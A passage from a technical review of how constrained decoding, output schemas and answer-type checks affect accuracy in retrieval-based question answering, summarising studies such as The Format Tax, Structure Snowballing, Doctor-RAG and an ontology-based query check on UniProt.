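| Netflix | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Restricting the output to a list of candidates requires knowing them in advance. A comparison question usually names them, so a program could copy them from the question. For a bridge question, such as which company a certain person founded, the task is to find the candidate. Schemas can describe numbers, dates and yes/no values without a list, but no grammar describes what makes a string the name of a company. A developer could ban the exact strings "Yes" and "No", but the model could still write "a technology company". The ban would also block correct answers to yes/no questions.

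### Whether the mask costs accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the expected accuracy of an answer if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the schema permits the correct answer. If $Y^*$ is the correct answer and $Z^*$ the product of the $Z_t$ along it, then

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z^*} \geq P(Y^*),$$

because $Z^*$ is at most 1. In the example, $Z^*$ is 0.4, and the probability of "Google" rises from 0.30 to 0.30 / 0.4 = 0.75. The guarantee disappears if the list leaves out the right answer, for instance because it has "Alphabet" where the reference has "Google".

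Even a harmless mask can miss much of the possible gain, because it works one token at a time. Suppose the permitted answers are "New York" and "Boston", but the model favours "New Zealand". It gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and "Boston" 0.2, and after "New" it gives "York" only 0.1. As complete answers, "New York" has a probability of 0.06 and "Boston" 0.2, so "Boston" should be chosen 77% of the time. Instead, it is chosen only 25% of the time, because the mask rescales "New" to 0.75 and "Boston" to 0.25, and then allows only "York" after "New". *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that try to correct this distortion, but its experiments suggest that the distortion accounts for only a small part of the accuracy that models lose when they write in a required format.

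They tested six open-weight models on maths, science and logic problems in four formats, including JSON. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. The models had to reason inside the required format, so the mask could alter their reasoning as well as their answers, a possibility that the proof by Nguyen and colleagues excludes. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy. Three newer closed models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format and no mask was applied, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59.4 points on maths when OpenAI's service enforced an XML grammar.

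In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, imposing a schema with room only for the answer raised valid output from 61.5% to 100% but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. Wrong answers in a valid schema rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The share of outputs that were both valid and correct hardly changed, from about 12% to 11%, because the unconstrained models had put many right answers into broken JSON. A developer who monitored only the rate of valid output would see a large improvement and miss the drop in accuracy.

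Constraints on the content of an answer are more useful. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish format constraints, which accept any string in the answer field, from validity constraints, which use the task to narrow down the possible answers. For a task that involved joining the last letters of four names, the validity constraint required exactly four letters. With the reasoning held fixed and a second model extracting the answer as plain text, the two constraints together raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points in six Qwen models. Across all the letter tasks, validity constraints alone raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. A list of candidate companies would also be a validity constraint, but the study tested such constraints mainly on maths and letter puzzles, with a preliminary experiment on filtering prohibited content. It did not test them on answers from retrieved passages.

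### Structure snowballing

Constrained decoding can also control how a model diagnoses its own mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tried this with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA. The model answers a question, and if the answer is wrong, the same model reflects on the failure and tries again, up to five times. In one condition it reflected in free text. In the other, a mask forced each reflection into a schema with two fields, an error class and a correction rule. The model chose from five classes:

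| Class | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Retrieval focus | The model started from the wrong paragraph or sentence. |
| Bridge failure | It found the first fact but not the entity that leads to the next one. |
| Hallucination | It stated something that is not in the passages. |
| Inference error | It had the information but made a mistake in logic or arithmetic. |
| Formatting mismatch | It reached the right conclusion but did not give it in the required format. |

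The last class could cover a model that works out "Google" but answers "Yes". Only the reflections were constrained, so the answers could take any form.

The model solved 50 of 100 questions with free reflection and 38 with structure forced by a schema. It solved 27 in both conditions, 23 only with free reflection and 11 only with the schema. McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result differed between conditions, gives a p-value of 0.059, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

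The schema led to nearly uniform diagnoses. Of 100 first diagnoses, 96 were "formatting mismatch" and four were "retrieval focus". For 58 questions, the model repeated the same formatting error on every attempt. Zhou calls this structure snowballing and describes it as an "alignment tax", meaning that the model spends effort on satisfying the schema and has less left for finding the real error. Under the schema, the model used an average of 4,006 reasoning tokens on the 23 questions it solved only with free reflection, compared with 2,850 on those it solved with both methods. Failure alone doesn't explain the difference, since the model also used fewer tokens on questions it never solved. But token counts can't show that attention to format caused the failures.

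The design also favoured free reflection. Zhou picked the questions based on an earlier run of that version, choosing 55 it had solved after at least one retry and 45 it had never solved. Some of those 55 successes were probably lucky, and a second method would not be lucky on the same questions. Zhou also did not test a prompt that listed the five classes without a mask, so the loss could come from the classes rather than from constrained decoding.

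Many of the formatting diagnoses may have been right. One question asked over how many centuries a cliff dwelling was built. The grader rejected "Three" because the reference was "three centuries". With free reflection, the model noted that its wording differed from the question's and then wrote "Three" again. With the schema, the model's correction rule was to write "Three centuries", and that answer passed. Zhou acknowledges that strict string matching is probably the main reason there were so many formatting diagnoses.

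In another example, the question was whether Lawson or American Music Club has more members. The model's first correction rule offered two possible answers, "Lawson" and "more members". The second is not a band, but the rule satisfied the schema because the rule field accepts any text.

### How far output format moves extraction scores

Output format can also have large effects in information extraction, where a model has to find all the names or events in a text. Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Lost in Formatting*, fine-tuned eight models on six datasets in six formats, more than 280 experiments in all. The formats carry the same information. For the sentence "Alice visited Paris.", two of them look like this:

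```text
((Alice; PER) (Paris; GPE))
Alice|B-PER visited|O Paris|B-GPE .|O
```

The first format lists only the entities, a person and a place. The second repeats the whole sentence and labels every word. On BC5CDR, a set of biomedical texts averaging 188 words and 19 entities, Llama 3.1 8B scored an F1 of 45.0% with the first format and 89.7% with the second. Models that wrote lists left out many entities or repeated one until they ran out of space, while labelling every word prevented both errors. On PHEE, a set of short drug-safety sentences with about one event each, the lists did slightly better. Trivial differences in format, such as JSON versus tuples, changed the average score by at most 2.3 points.

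Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026), in *Format Matters*, found similar effects in 13 open-weight models without fine-tuning. Switching between JSON, XML and key-value pairs changed F1 by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and dataset. They recommend using a small test set to choose the format for each combination of model and dataset.

These figures don't apply to questions with a single answer, where a model has no long list to leave incomplete. Do and colleagues studied a broader range of tasks, and used better prompts and fine-tuning on examples in various formats to make ChatGPT's scores depend less on how the model marked its final answer. The variance in scores across ways of marking it fell from 235.33 to 0.71 squared percentage points, which is a drop in standard deviation from about 15 points to less than one.

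### Doctor-RAG: repairing from the first error

*Doctor-RAG* takes a completed run that failed exact match, finds the earliest error and redoes only what follows. Jiao and colleagues trained a small model to diagnose each failure by imitating a larger one, Qwen3.5-Plus. For a reasoning error, the system keeps the steps before the mistake and reasons again from the passages it already has. If the search returned the wrong passages, it rewrites the query, and if the query was misguided, it plans a new search. For a format error, it rewrites only the final answer.

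The table shows the larger model's labels for 3,131 failures from three multi-hop datasets, and how many of each type the system repaired.

| Error type | Failures | Share | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 376 | 12.0% | 39.5% |
| Reasoning | 420 | 13.4% | 24.1% |
| Retriever | 1,633 | 52.2% | 17.1% |
| Search | 702 | 22.4% | 13.1% |

Format errors were the easiest to repair and accounted for just under a quarter of all successful repairs. In one setup with Qwen3-8B, *Doctor-RAG* repaired 21.8% of failures on average, compared with 12.2% for running the system again. It also took less than half as long on each dataset.

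Both steps use help that a deployed system wouldn't have. The diagnosing model is given the reference answer, which doesn't exist for a real user's question. To repair a format error, the system writes at least ten versions of the answer, and the repair counts if any of them matches the reference, though a user would need a single answer. Even so, about 60% of the format errors weren't repaired, which suggests that the exact wording of a reference can be hard to guess.

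Answering "Yes" instead of "Google" isn't a format error in this scheme, so if the evidence is sufficient, the answer would go to the reasoning repair. That repair might help because the model is prompted for "a single entity, name, or short phrase", but an answer of the wrong type, such as "a technology company", also fits that description. Jiao and colleagues don't report how many reasoning errors involved the wrong type of answer.

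### Stating the type first, then checking the answer

In a more direct remedy, a model or program first writes down what kind of answer the question calls for, such as "the name of one of the two companies", before the reader gets the passages. A second step compares the reader's answer with that description, and if they don't match, the reader answers again using the same evidence. The first step resembles the classifiers in older HotpotQA readers, but the description can be more precise than "yes", "no" or "span". Unlike *Doctor-RAG*'s diagnosis, the check doesn't need a reference answer.

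The table compares the remedies on the four faulty replies to the revenue question.

| Reply | Schema with a text field | Schema with two names | *Doctor-RAG*'s format repair | Type check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | allows it | prevents it | does not apply | rejects it |
| a technology company | allows it | prevents it | does not apply | rejects it if the description requires a name |
| Google reported higher revenue | allows it | prevents it | shortens it | accepts it |
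| Netflix | allows it | allows it | does not apply | accepts it |

The check could be combined with a schema. The reader would answer freely, and a second call would turn the answer into one of the two names. But the second call might choose a name even when the reader's answer didn't give one, as the answer extractors tested by Molfese and colleagues often did.

Parts of this method already exist. *StressEval* (2026), which builds new test questions from models' failures, defines a "type constraint violation" as returning an entity of the wrong type, such as a place when the question calls for a person. *DenoiseFlow* (2026), a system for making agents more reliable, uses a verification prompt to check whether the answer matches a stated expected format. For questions about a text, it uses a separate prompt to check whether the answer addresses the question, but that prompt doesn't state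 a type. Neither paper appears to measure how much a type check improves answers from retrieved passages.

### A test on knowledge graphs

In the closest direct test, *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) had seven models answer questions by writing queries for UniProt, a protein database. UniProt has an ontology, a formal description of what kinds of things it contains and how they can be related. A program used the ontology to check, for example, whether a query applied a property to the right kind of thing. If the check failed, the model got one more try.

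The check flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the right ones, so its flags were hardly better than random. Most of the false alarms that two annotators reviewed came from terms that the database uses but the ontology doesn't define. A description written for each question would avoid that problem, though it could be wrong in other ways.

Whether a check helps also depends on the retry. Let $w$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong answers flagged and $a$ the share of right answers flagged. Let $f$ be the share of flagged wrong answers that the retry fixes, and $k$ the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

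$$\Delta = w\,c\,f - (1 - w)\,a\,k.$$

The table applies this to the published rates, assuming that a quarter of answers are wrong. Two of the checks use ontologies that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from the same summary of the database.

| Source of the check | Wrong flagged | Right flagged | Fixed | Spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 28.3% | 1.0% | +1.2 points |
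| Patterns in the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 1.0% | +0.1 points |
| Claude, first version | 6.7% | 3.2% | 11.4% | 24.2% | −0.4 points |
| Claude, third version | 43.4% | 24.3% | 30.8% | 6.0% | +2.2 points |

The third check did best even though it raised the most false alarms, because models usually kept their right answers when asked to try again. The first version from Claude raised few false alarms, but models abandoned a quarter of the right answers it flagged.

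Orzechowski and colleagues also give an invented example of an error that type checks miss, in which a model asked who founded Dublin writes a query for people born there. The query returns people, so every type fits, but the answer is wrong. In most of the missed errors that annotators examined, the query likewise followed the wrong relation or had the wrong filter. A model judge given the question caught more errors, and its flags were 15.8 points more precise than random ones. But when models retried with the judge's explanation, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

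The test compares a query with the structure of a database, whereas the two-step method compares a final answer with the type that the question calls for. A bare "Yes" to a "which company" question should be much easier to catch than a wrong relation in a query, so these catch rates are probably too pessimistic for that error. The false alarms are a more relevant warning. If 2% of a system's answers had the wrong type, a check that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise almost three false alarms for every real error it caught.
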